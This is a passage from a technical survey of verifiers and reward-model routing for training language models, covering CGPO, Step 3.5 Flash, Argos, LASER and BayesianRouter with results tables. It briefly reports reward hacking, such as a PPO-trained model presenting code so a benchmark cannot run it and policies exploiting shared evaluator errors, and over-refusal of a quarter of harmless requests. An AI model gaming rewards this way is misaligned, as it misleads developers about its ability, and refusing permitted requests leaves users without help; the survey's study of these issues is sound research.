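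PPO's score collapsed on programming problems without examples, though the model still solved 66% of them when it saw four examples. Optimizing the preference score had probably taught it to present its code in a way that the benchmark could not run. CGPO's rise from 15% to 76% therefore looks less like a gain in programming skill. With four examples, the policy-gradient version improved by only one point. Ordinary DPO, continued for longer and with no modules, reached 59% without examples.

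On safety, the policy-gradient version of CGPO refused only 4% of harmless requests but gave more unsafe responses than the model it started from. The version with DPO pairs gave the fewest unsafe responses but refused nearly a quarter of harmless requests. CGPO puts the two goals in separate categories instead of adding them together, but it still trains one model for both. It also weights each category's updates when combining them, and Xu and colleagues leave automatic tuning of those weights for future work.

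The comparison with PPO changes the reward models, the calibration and the modules at once, so the ablation is better evidence about the modules. Xu and colleagues removed all the modules from the policy-gradient version and kept everything else the same. After about 180 steps, its scores on programming without examples fell much as PPO's had. Its scores on mathematics and on programming with examples rose less than they did with the modules.

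The comparison removed all the modules at once, however, and covers only mathematics and code. It supports checks that compare a response with a stored answer or run tests, but does not show how much the language-model checks for factuality, false refusal or safety added.

### Step 3.5 Flash: a verifier for each kind of prompt

By 2026 developers were using the same idea to train much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) is the technical report for StepFun's open model of the same name, which has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion of them for each token. The model's reward system separates tasks with verifiable results from those without.

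| Kind of task | Check | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, instruction following | Rule-based checkers | A reward from the rule |
| Code | Test cases in an isolated environment | A graded reward instead of strict pass or fail |
| Science and mathematics (STEM) | GPT-OSS-120B with a reference answer | Correct or incorrect |
| Open-ended requests | Generative reward model | Chance of beating a reference response |
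| Web search | Language model that matches entities | A score |
| Research reports | Language model with a rubric | A binary reward for each criterion |

For logic, instruction following, code and STEM, the reward is the verifier's output, with no preference score. Polished prose therefore cannot compensate for a wrong answer, but the reward also does not distinguish a clear correct solution from a confusing one unless the verifier's rules cover clarity.

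The STEM verifier prompts GPT-OSS-120B to reject a response that lacks a clear final answer or repeats itself, and then to decide whether the answer is equivalent to the reference, allowing for rounding. If it is, the verifier checks each reasoning step and rejects the response if any contains an error. It also checks that the response follows the required format and answers every part of the question.

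The StepFun team compared this verifier with math-verify, a rule-based tool that parses mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal. Over 450 steps of reinforcement learning on an internal model, training with language-model verifiers gave 2.0% better results on average. The report gives no breakdown by benchmark and no measure of variation.

The gain could have more than one cause. A language model can accept a correct answer that a parser fails to read, such as the name of an organelle or a number written out in words. With the StepFun prompt, the model also rejects right answers that follow from wrong reasoning, which math-verify cannot do. A developer who wanted only the first benefit would need to test a verifier that compares only final answers.

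The extra accuracy requires more compute. For reasoning tasks, the StepFun team samples 16 responses to each of 256 prompts in every round, 4,096 in total. Rules check the logic and code responses, but a model with 120 billion parameters judges every STEM response.

Open-ended requests go to a generative reward model that reasons in text before it compares a response with a fixed reference. The system converts the model's confidence that the response is better into a win rate using the Bradley–Terry formula. The model compares every response to a prompt with the same reference, so the scores can be used to rank many responses even though the model compares only two at a time. The system lowers the model's confidence in long responses so that training does not make responses steadily longer.

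This route also has a gate that sets the reward to zero, whatever the win rate, if a response contains fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent use of language. The report does not describe how the system detects these problems.

A second model, MetaRM, helped train the generative reward model. It reduced the training reward when the reward model picked the right response for a bad reason. Over 200 steps, adding MetaRM improved results on every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%.

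For research reports, a language model first marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The StepFun team found that the "partially satisfied" mark often disagreed with experts' preferences, so they converted the three marks into a binary reward, which gave a clearer signal and faster training. Their reward for code is graded, but there the partial credit comes from an exact count of tests passed, not from a language model's judgment.

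StepFun's categories work partly because the team chose prompts to fit them. Before training, it removed prompts that contained images or external links, and open-ended prompts without a unique final answer, so a verifier that needs a reference answer always has one.

### Rules first, then a language model

Within a single category of task, a system can run a rule first and pass the case to a language model only if the rule's result is inconclusive. This order could suit training agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. *SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, trains such agents on synthetic questions with known answers, so a rule could compare an agent's answer with the known one.

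Suppose an agent is asked for the highest mountain on Earth and the stored answer is "Mount Everest". If the agent replies "Mount Everest", a string comparison confirms the answer with almost no computation. If it replies "Qomolangma", the strings do not match, although the answer is correct. A rule with only two outcomes would mark it wrong, as CGPO's mathematics module does with an answer in an unexpected format. A rule that can also return "inconclusive" passes the case to a language model, which can probably recognize that both names refer to the same mountain.

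Most of the benefit depends on what counts as inconclusive. If the rule treats every mismatch as inconclusive, the language model has to judge every wrong answer, and the system saves little on hard questions, where most answers are wrong. If the rule treats every mismatch as wrong, the language model never checks the correct answers that the rule failed to recognize. The rule can also accept a wrong answer without a second check. For example, "Mount Everest is not the highest mountain" contains the stored string, so a rule that only looks for the string would accept it.

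This order suits cases where rules take little compute and are rarely wrong when they return a verdict. Scoring, mostly by a language model, took up most of VerIF's training time, so deciding even a modest share of cases by rule would save time.

### When a classifier has to pick the category

Developers who did not collect the prompts themselves need a way to identify each prompt's type of task. Xu and colleagues suggest prompting a language model, and a developer could also train a small classifier. Either method will sometimes misclassify a prompt, and in CGPO that can give the prompt the wrong reward model as well as the wrong modules. For example, a dangerous request classified as general chat is scored for helpfulness but not checked for safety.

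Even a low rate of misclassification can matter in training. If a classifier misplaced 1% of a million prompts, 10,000 would get the wrong checks, and the model could learn from these errors if they fell mainly on one kind of prompt.

### Instructions that fit more than one category

A fixed route is enough when each prompt has one main requirement and the developer has stored the data required for the check. School mathematics problems with known answers and programming exercises with tests meet both conditions. The developer can inspect the assignments before training, and applying them takes no extra computation.

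In CGPO's scheme, the request for a biography of Qomolangma within 100 words could belong to general chat or to instruction following. General chat would apply the style and false refusal modules but not count the words, while instruction following would count the words but not check the date of the first ascent. Whichever category the developer picks, only the helpfulness score is left to catch the errors that its modules don't check for. RewardAgent's router decides on each check separately, so it can select both the word count and the date check.

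More categories would help only up to a point. Six checks that can each apply or not make 64 combinations, and few datasets would have enough prompts for all of them. Labeling each prompt with every check it needs is simpler, as VerIF does when it marks each constraint to be checked by code or by a language model. This works well if the developer writes the prompts, but labeling prompts from users again requires a router.

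A classifier may correctly recognize a user's new question as mathematics, but CGPO's module still can't check the response without a stored answer to compare it with. Unit tests have the same limitation, since a new coding request may come without any. Choosing the best of several responses to a live request therefore requires checks that produce their own evidence, as RewardAgent's do when they search or write code.

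Finally, a fixed route, like RewardAgent's router, cannot depend on what a response contains. Two answers to the same chemistry question may reach the same result, one by calculating it and the other by citing a published value. The first needs its arithmetic checked and the second needs its source checked, but a label on the question would send both to the same checks.

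## Argos: scoring tools chosen for each training sample

Argos chooses its checks after it has seen the response. A team at Microsoft Research released it in December 2025 as a verifier for reinforcement learning of multimodal models, which take images and video as well as text. Developers usually reward such models for the final answer alone, so a model that correctly guesses the number of dogs in a picture gets the same reward as one that counts them. A Microsoft blog post from January 2026, *Argos*, gives the example of a visual assistant in smart glasses that describes objects that aren't there.

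### What Argos scores

Argos scores up to three properties of a response, and it has several tools for most of them.

| Property | What Argos compares | Tools in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The response's answer and a stored correct answer | String matching, relative accuracy, a language model that compares meanings |
| Location in space and time | The places and moments the response cites and the image or video itself | Grounding DINO (finds objects named in text), SAM-2 (outlines objects), a pointing model, the vision-language model GLM-4.5V |
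| Quality of the reasoning | The reasoning and the question, image and answer | A language model |

Tools can only check locations that the response states, so the team trains its model to state them. When the model mentions an object, it adds a tag with the object's name and image coordinates. For video, it also cites frame numbers and times in seconds.

Extracting these references from an image response takes a simple text pattern. Video responses are messier, so GPT-4o sorts their references into three kinds: points in a frame, descriptions of a single frame, and descriptions of a longer segment. The object tools check the points. GLM-4.5V looks at the cited frames and gives each description 0 or 1. Argos then averages the scores within each kind and averages the results:

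$$s_{\text{loc}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} s_{kj}$$

Here K is the set of kinds that occur in the response, n_k is the number of references of kind k, and s_kj is the score of one reference. The formula averages scores within each kind first and then across kinds, so a response with ten correct points and one wrong segment description gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Counting all eleven references equally would give 0.91. A single verdict from GLM-4.5V can therefore halve the location score, and a model in training could learn to stop describing segments.

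### How the selector chooses

The selector is a prompted model, like RewardAgent's router. Its prompt describes the scoring functions and asks it to plan which ones to run and in what order. It receives the question, the response, the stored answer, and the image or video, which is much more than RewardAgent's router receives.

Choosing tools for each sample lets Argos match the checks to what a response contains. For example, exact matching suits an answer of "4", and a comparison of meanings suits a full sentence. But two responses to the same question may get different tools, and some tools are more lenient than others. The team trains with GRPO, so a response could outscore the others in its group because it got a more lenient tool.

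Like CGPO's mathematics module, Argos also needs a stored answer, which mostly limits it to training.

### The gate and one sample

Argos combines the scores with what Microsoft calls a gated aggregation function, which emphasizes the reasoning checks only when the final answer is correct. The purpose is to keep unreliable scores from dominating training. A simplified version, written here for illustration, is

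$$r = s_{\text{ans}} + g \cdot \big(w_{\text{loc}}\, s_{\text{loc}} + w_{\text{reas}}\, s_{\text{reas}}\big)$$

where s_ans, s_loc and s_reas are the scores for the answer, the locations and the reasoning, the w terms are weights, and g is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

One of the team's own examples is an image of a few simple solids with the question of how many objects there are. The response names a large brown cylinder, a small brown sphere, a gray metallic cube and a small yellow cube, gives a point for each, and answers four. Argos would process it in these steps:

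1. **Select.** The selector would probably choose exact matching for the number, the reasoning check, and a location check. The pool has one location function for natural images and another for synthetic ones, such as charts, screenshots and diagrams. A computer-drawn scene of solids fits neither description neatly, so the selector could easily pick the wrong one.
2. **Extract.** A text pattern finds the four points and their names.
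3. **Score.** The location tool tests whether each point falls on the named object, exact matching compares "4" with the stored answer, and a language model grades the reasoning.
4. **Combine.** The gate opens because the answer is right, and all three scores enter the reward.

The table compares this response with two others, using invented scores and weights of 0.5 each for location and reasoning. In the first response, one of the four points misses its object.

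| Response | Answer | Location | Reasoning | Answer-only reward | Sum without gate | Sum with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, with points for each object | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Four, a guess with no points | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Five, after pointing correctly and miscounting | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

The answer-only reward gives the first two responses the same score. The ungated sum separates them, but it scores the miscount almost as high as the guess. With weights of 1, the miscount would score higher, 1.9 to 1.2. The gate prevents good pointing from making up for a wrong answer.

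In CGPO, any failed module sets the reward to zero. In this version of the Argos gate, only a wrong answer does. If a location tool misses a correct point, the response loses part of its bonus. This makes sense when the answer check is far more reliable than the other checks.

### Filtering the training data

Before reinforcement learning, the team also used Argos to select worked examples for the model to imitate. GPT-4o listed the relevant objects and events, a pointing model called Molmo-7B located the objects, and the team drew the coordinates onto the images or video frames. GLM-4.1V, a reasoning model, then wrote eight solutions for each question. Argos scored them, and the team dropped a question if its best solution scored below 0.7. About 3.1% of the solutions were usable.

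This left about 85,000 images and videos for the first stage of training and about 4,500 more for reinforcement learning. The model being trained was Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

### Results against other models

The main comparison is with the untrained Qwen2.5-VL and with Video-R1, an earlier video reasoning model that another team trained with reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks.

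| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Video-R1 | Argos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | Visual perception | 54.4 | 49.0 | 56.0 |
| MindCube (small version) | Spatial reasoning from several views | 34.9 | 31.9 | 39.6 |
| CV-Bench, 3D part | Spatial relations in depth | 77.9 | 57.2 | 82.0 |
| CounterCurate | Left and right, up and down | 61.4 | 63.6 | 85.3 |
| HallusionBench | Resistance to visual hallucination | 42.4 | 25.8 | 46.6 |
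| EB-Alfred | Planning household tasks | 1.9 | 10.0 | 14.7 |
| EB-Habitat | Planning the rearrangement of objects | 9.0 | 16.2 | 20.7 |
| LIBERO | Controlling a simulated robot arm | 80.1 | 83.5 | 84.2 |

The Argos-trained model leads in every row. It gains nearly 24 points over Qwen2.5-VL on CounterCurate and 1.6 on BLINK, although the team describes the BLINK gain as over 12%. On LIBERO it leads on average, but Video-R1 did better on three of the five groups of tasks.

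Video-R1 learned from different data, about three times as much of it, so these results say little about what the verifier contributed.

### Training without the verifier

To isolate the verifier's effect, the team ran a smaller experiment with two training runs on the same set of counting questions. Both runs started from the same model, which had already learned from the filtered examples. One used Argos for the reward, and the other rewarded only the final answer. The team tested both on 1,500 questions from a different dataset over 15 steps of training.

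| Measure | At the start | After 15 steps, answer-only reward | After 15 steps, Argos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | About 54% | About 50% | Slightly above 54% |
| Correct locations | About 39% | About 10% | Just above 50% |

The answer-only model nearly stopped locating objects correctly, even though it had learned to do so from 85,000 examples. The team concludes that such models "invariably collapse to ungrounded solutions" when reinforcement learning doesn't include the verifier.

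"Invariably" is a strong word for one short run per reward on one kind of question. Argos also rewards location accuracy, so an improvement there is expected, while the answer-only reward did not encourage the model to keep writing coordinates. That model's location accuracy may have dropped to 10% because it stopped using the image, or only because it stopped reporting locations. Answer accuracy is the better test because both runs rewarded it. The gap of about 4 points is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce on 1,500 questions, but much smaller than the gap in location accuracy. Microsoft describes the Argos model's accuracy as improving steadily, but its chart shows a slight rise and then a flat line.

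In a second experiment, the team trained on about 1,500 samples and removed the reward terms one at a time, first reasoning and then location. The first column of numbers below repeats the untrained model's scores.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL | Answer only | Answer and location | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 54.4 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| MindCube (small version) | 34.9 | 36.3 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
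| CV-Bench | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 | 79.5 |
| CV-Bench, 3D part | 77.9 | 80.5 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| CounterCurate | 61.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| SugarCrepe (matching captions to images) | 85.2 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| EB-Habitat | 9.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

Using all three terms gave the best score on every benchmark except CounterCurate, usually by a point or two. Adding only the location term to the answer reward lowered four of the seven scores.

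The answer-only model achieved the whole gain on CounterCurate and 9.4 of the 9.8 points gained on EB-Habitat. It got no location or reasoning reward during reinforcement learning, so those gains must come from the filtered examples, the answer reward or both. Argos may therefore have helped more as a filter for training data than as a source of rewards.

Neither experiment tests the selector. Both change which properties count towards the reward, and neither compares Argos with a version that runs every tool on every response or assigns tools by dataset. Argos's most distinctive feature, choosing tools for each sample, therefore has the least evidence.

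### The argument for combining noisy scorers

The team also offers a theoretical reason to expect several weak scorers to work together. Suppose a response a has m true qualities R₁(a), …, R_m(a), such as correctness and grounding. Scorer i returns a distorted and noisy version of one of them:

$$\hat{R}_i(a) = f(R_i(a)) + \varepsilon_i(a)$$

The function f always increases with the true quality, and the errors εᵢ are independent with the same mean μ. They are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Training maximizes the weighted sum of the m scores.

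Now take a response a′ that beats a by at least δ on every quality. Let δ_f be the smallest rise in f that an improvement of δ can cause. The sum favours a′ by at least δ_f for each unit of weight, so its lead grows in proportion to m. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of m. A standard tail bound then limits the chance of ranking the two responses the wrong way round:

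$$P\big(\hat{R}(a) \ge \hat{R}(a')\big) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m\, w_{\min}^2\, \delta_f^2}{4\,\sigma^2\, w_{\max}^2}\right)$$

where w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest weights. The bound shrinks exponentially as scorers are added. If the system picks the best of N responses, the chance that some other candidate beats its choice by δ on every quality is at most N times this bound.

That guarantee is limited because it applies only when one response is better than another on everything. A wrong answer with the best reasoning in the batch satisfies it, since no other response beats it on reasoning. The argument also assumes fixed weights, but the gate changes them depending on the answer, and the selector changes which scorers are used. A scorer that returns only 0 or 1 may also give two responses of different quality the same score, in which case δ_f is zero and the bound gives no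 guarantee.

### When scorers share errors

The condition on large errors is easy to meet, because any score confined to a fixed range satisfies it. The independence condition is harder to meet. The true qualities, and hence the scores, can be correlated, but the proof requires the errors to be independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far language models fall short of this. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

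$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli found a φ̄ of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. The panel was 72.0% accurate, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges. A panel of any size with this correlation could never be worth more than about 2.6 judges.

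The table adds the same correlation to the team's argument. It gives the chance that the sum ranks the worse response first, assuming equal weights, normally distributed errors and a one-σ lead for the better response on every quality.

| Number of scorers | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 9 | 2% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 13% |

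With errors this correlated, no number of scorers does as well as three independent ones.

Argos probably has fewer shared errors than Kohli's panel because its tools measure different properties. String matching, for example, is unlikely to fail on the same responses as an object detector. But GPT-4o extracts the references from every video response, so one extraction error can affect several scores. GLM-4.5V also judges video descriptions from a model that learned from solutions by GLM-4.1V, an earlier model in the same series, and the two GLM models may well have the same blind spots. A judge from a different model family might not fix that. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that shared errors remained across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

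Shared errors are also hard to notice during training. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the errors of a group of evaluators into a shared part and a part that differs between them. Averaging cancels the differing part and leaves the shared part. A developer who watches for disagreement between scorers would therefore miss the errors that a model in training can exploit most easily. In Argos, the stored answer offers some protection, because a response has to be correct before the weaker scorers can add to its reward.

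## LASER and BayesianRouter: learning which reward model to trust

RewardAgent and Argos choose checks by following a prompt, and CGPO follows a table its developers filled in. LASER and BayesianRouter instead learn from data which evaluator to use. They choose among whole reward models, not verification modules, and always pick exactly one. A learned router for verification modules would need to be able to call several modules or none, and would need data on when each module is right and when there is nothing for it to check.

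LASER and BayesianRouter both label pairs of responses for DPO training. Routing could help because reward models have different strengths. On RewardBench 2, Wu and Lu found that a small Skywork model picked the right response in 90.1% of mathematics pairs but only 77.6% of factuality pairs, while GRM-Llama3.2-3B reached 81.2% in mathematics and 84.3% in factuality. A good router would use the Skywork model for mathematics and the GRM model for facts, and would need only one reward model per pair.

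### Learning by trial: bandits

A gambler with several slot machines can learn how well each one pays only by playing it. Staying with the machine that has paid best so far may mean missing a better one, but trying the others costs money. This is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. In reward model routing, each reward model is an arm, and the router gets feedback only on the model it picked.

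Thompson sampling is one way to balance the two aims. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes the version in which each result is either a success or a failure. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate. In each round it draws one random value from every distribution, plays the arm with the highest draw and updates that arm's distribution with the result. Suppose one arm has succeeded in 8 of 10 plays and another in 1 of 2. If the algorithm began with no preference, the second arm gets the higher draw about 18% of the time, because two plays are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the algorithm mostly plays the better arm.

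This version ignores what each case is about. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026), which routes questions among language models, points out that this version pools all queries and so learns only each model's average accuracy. A reward model that is right on 95% of mathematics pairs and 65% of chat pairs would appear 80% accurate on both if the two kinds were equally common. A contextual bandit avoids this by also using a description of the current case.

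### LASER: one reward model per batch

In *LASeR*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) used a contextual bandit to choose reward models during training. For each batch, LASER works as follows:

1. **Describe the batch.** The language model in training converts each of 16 prompts into a vector, and LASER averages the vectors into one context vector c.
2. **Choose.** The bandit picks one reward model for the whole batch.
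3. **Label.** The language model writes 30 responses to each prompt, the chosen reward model scores them, and LASER samples 10 pairs of better and worse responses per prompt.
4. **Train.** The language model trains on these pairs.
5. **Learn from the result.** The bandit receives the negative of the training loss as its feedback, so a lower loss counts in favour of the reward model that labelled the batch.

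The bandit algorithm is LinUCB, which picks the reward model k with the highest value of

$$c^\top \hat{\theta}_k + \alpha \sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}$$

The first term is the feedback predicted for model k in this context, where θ̂ₖ is a vector of learned weights. The second is an uncertainty bonus scaled by α. The matrix Aₖ records the contexts in which the algorithm has used model k. It starts as the identity matrix, and each use adds c cᵀ to it. If c has length 1, the bonus starts at α and falls to 0.30α after the algorithm has used model k on ten batches with the same context, so the algorithm tries unfamiliar models early and then relies more on its estimates.

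Nguyen and colleagues used four chat models with 7 billion parameters as reward models, scoring each response by the log-probability that the model assigned to it. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B after training on three sets of questions: StrategyQA (commonsense reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics), and MMLU (academic subjects).

| Reward model used for labels | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
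|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no preference training) | 80.4 | 69.4 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| Zephyr, the leader on RewardBench | 84.3 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen1.5, the best single model in hindsight | 84.8 | 73.1 | 67.5 | 75.1 |
| Random choice for each batch | 84.4 | 72.0 | 67.9 | 74.7 |
| Classifier trained on RewardBench | 83.1 | 72.7 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| Average of all four scores | 83.0 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
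| Pairs on which the four models agree most | 84.0 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 75.4 |
| LASER | 86.0 | 74.8 | 68.2 | 76.3 |

LASER beat the best single reward model by 1.2 points on average. Over five runs, its standard deviation on each dataset was below 0.3 points, so the gain is small but probably real. Averaging the four models' scores did worse than choosing a model at random. Training with averaged scores also took about twice as long as with LASER, since every model had to score every response.

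On WildChat, a collection of real requests to chatbots, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the trained models' responses. The model trained with LASER won 56.3% of comparisons against the one trained with Zephyr and 72.7% against the one trained on average scores. The test setup made LASER's task somewhat easier, because a separate classifier had sorted the prompts so that every batch came from a single category, such as mathematics or creative writing. The bandit therefore had to learn something close to CGPO's table matching categories to reward models. It chose sensibly, using Qwen1.5 for about half of the mathematics prompts and other models more often for creative writing.

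The context seems to have contributed little on the reasoning questions. Nguyen and colleagues also ran LASER with Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores context, and it averaged 76.4, nearly the same as LinUCB's 76.3. Each dataset contains one broad kind of question, so learning which reward models suit the dataset as a whole may be enough.

A bandit also has a cold-start problem, because it starts with no information about its arms and the language model trains on poor choices while the bandit learns. Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid this by reusing a bandit that had already learned on WildChat. The average was 76.2, no better than starting from scratch, so the slow start did LASER little harm in this experiment.

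### BayesianRouter's offline stage

Wu and Lu see three weaknesses in LASER. It picks one reward model for a whole batch even if the prompts need different ones, it starts with no knowledge of the reward models, and it explores too little. In their runs, LinUCB often settled on a single model after a few batches. Their system, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of responses and learns about the models before training begins.

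The offline stage uses 50,402 labelled pairs from RM-Bench and HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Wu and Lu ran each of their four reward models on every pair and recorded 1 if the model picked the response labelled as better and 0 otherwise. For HelpSteer3, a 1 means only that the reward model agreed with the annotators.

The router then learns to predict these records. A small language model with 135 million parameters encodes the prompt with one response as a vector e and the prompt with the other response as e′. A single network layer turns them into a description of the pair:

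$$h = \mathrm{MLP}\big([\,e + e'\,;\; |e - e'|\,]\big)$$

The semicolon joins the two vectors end to end. Swapping the responses changes neither the sum nor the absolute difference, so the router's choice cannot depend on their order.

Two prediction heads share this description. The main one applies the Bradley–Terry model to reward models instead of responses. It learns a vector Eₙ for each reward model n and gives the model an ability score sₙ = h · Eₙ for the pair. Training uses only cases where one reward model was right and another was wrong, and minimizes

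$$-\log \sigma(s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}})$$

These cases show which model to prefer, but they leave out pairs that every model got right or every model got wrong. A second head trains on all the pairs, predicting separately for each reward model whether it picks the labelled response. Its loss has a weight of 0.2. After training, Wu and Lu discard this head and keep the vectors Eₙ.

Nguyen and colleagues' classifier, in the table above, was also trained on labelled pairs, but it did slightly worse than random choice. It had fewer than 3,000 training examples and used only the prompt as input. Among the reward models that ranked a pair correctly, it treated the one with the widest gap between its two scores as the best, but such gaps are hard to compare across models.

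### The online stage and a worked selection

During DPO training, the router treats each reward model's usefulness on a pair as a weighted sum of the features in h:

$$r = w_n^\top h + \varepsilon, \qquad w_n \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_n, \Sigma_n)$$

Here r is the feedback, ε is noise with variance 1, and the normal distribution with mean μₙ and covariance Σₙ represents the router's uncertainty about the weights wₙ. Thompson sampling draws a set of weights for each model and picks the model with the highest wₙ · h. To avoid a cold start, Wu and Lu set each starting mean μₙ to the offline vector Eₙ, with a variance of 0.02 for each weight.

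This example uses invented numbers and only two features. The system needs a label for the two biographies of Qomolangma, and the encoder represents the pair as h = (0.8, 0.6).

| Reward model | Starting mean | Expected score | Weights drawn | Score from the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.90, 0.20) | 0.84 | (0.80, 0.15) | 0.73 |
| B | (0.50, 0.60) | 0.76 | (0.62, 0.65) | **0.89** |
| C | (0.20, 0.30) | 0.34 | (0.25, 0.20) | 0.32 |

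The router picks B, although A has the higher expected score. With these variances, B's draw beats A's about a third of the time, while C's does so less than 1% of the time. The router therefore keeps testing B and rarely uses a label on C.

B then labels the pair, the language model trains on the label, and the router updates B's distribution:

$$\Sigma_n' = \Big(\Sigma_n^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\, h h^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_n' = \Sigma_n'\Big(\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \hat r\, h\Big)$$

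where σ² is the noise variance and r̂ is the feedback on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose r̂ is 1. B's expected score rises from 0.76 to about 0.765, so one pair barely changes it. The starting variance of 0.02 gives the offline estimate as much weight as 50 pairs that point in the same direction as this one. Without the offline stage, Wu and Lu start from means of zero and a variance of 1, and a single pair then moves the estimate halfway to the observed feedback.

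The handover from offline to online has a weakness because the scores may start on the wrong scale. Offline, only differences between scores matter, as in any Bradley–Terry model, but online the scores have to predict feedback between 0 and 1. If they all start well above 1, the router lowers its estimate of whichever model it uses, which makes it more likely to switch to another. If they start below 0, each use raises the estimate and makes the router more likely to stay with that model. Wu and Lu describe the two sets of weights as closely aligned and mention no rescaling.

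### Results after DPO training

Wu and Lu trained a Llama 3 model for one pass through each training set, using a pool of the four reward models. The figures for the instruction-following benchmarks are the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against its starting point, as judged by GPT-4. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult user requests. The figures for GSM8K and MMLU are accuracy.

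| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 67.6 | 54.3 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B alone | 61.9 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 74.2 | 57.0 |
| Skywork alone | 60.4 | 52.5 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 56.3 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 53.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| All four, weighted by agreement | 61.7 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 56.4 |
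| LASER | 60.5 | 51.3 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| BayesianRouter, online part only | 61.0 | 53.8 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 56.6 |
| BayesianRouter, offline part only | 61.6 | 57.5 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 56.9 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

BayesianRouter came first on all five benchmarks, beating even the best single model on each. Its margins over that model were small, at 11 of 805 prompts on AlpacaEval 2, two of 80 conversations on MT-Bench, seven of 500 requests on Arena-Hard, 15 of 1,319 problems on GSM8K and 10 of 2,809 questions on MMLU. Any one of these differences could be chance. The lead on all five is better evidence, although the first three benchmarks test the same trained model and so do not count as separate confirmations.

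LASER did worse here than GRM-Llama3.2-3B alone on every benchmark, but in its original paper it beat each individual reward model on average. The two experiments used different reward models, numbers of responses and lengths of training, and developers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

On its own, BayesianRouter's offline part roughly matched the best single reward model, and its online part mostly fell below it. How the two parts are combined also matters. When Wu and Lu ran the two routers separately and took a weighted average of their outputs, the result scored below the offline part alone on all five benchmarks, even with the best of three weights.

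Routing adds some computation because the encoder reads every pair. In a timing test with eight reward models, BayesianRouter was slower than the fastest model alone, but much faster than a majority vote or the slowest model alone. LASER was slightly faster than BayesianRouter because it reuses vectors from the language model being trained.

### How often the router picks a model that is right

Results after training show only indirectly whether the router chose well, so Wu and Lu tested the offline router on labelled pairs from HelpSteer3's test set and from RewardBench 2, which the router had not seen. They removed pairs that all four reward models got wrong, so a perfect router would score 100%. The table leaves out the weakest reward model. Its last five columns are parts of RewardBench 2, and the focus part tests whether a response stays on topic.

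| Label from | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 81.4 | 87.7 | 84.3 | 68.4 | 81.2 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 79.5 | 85.9 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 79.0 | 97.6 | 90.9 |
| Skywork | 81.1 | 85.3 | 77.6 | 70.9 | 90.1 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| Majority vote | 83.2 | 85.6 | 77.7 | 67.7 | 85.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
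| Random choice | 79.8 | 84.5 | 79.9 | 66.0 | 82.8 | 92.8 | 87.8 |
| Offline router | 90.3 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 65.6 | 86.8 | 96.2 | 92.1 |

On HelpSteer3, the router beat the best single model by nearly 9 points. On RewardBench 2, its lead shrank to about 0.3 points, or eight of 2,939 pairs. The router had learned much more about which model agrees with HelpSteer3's annotators than about which model to trust on other data.

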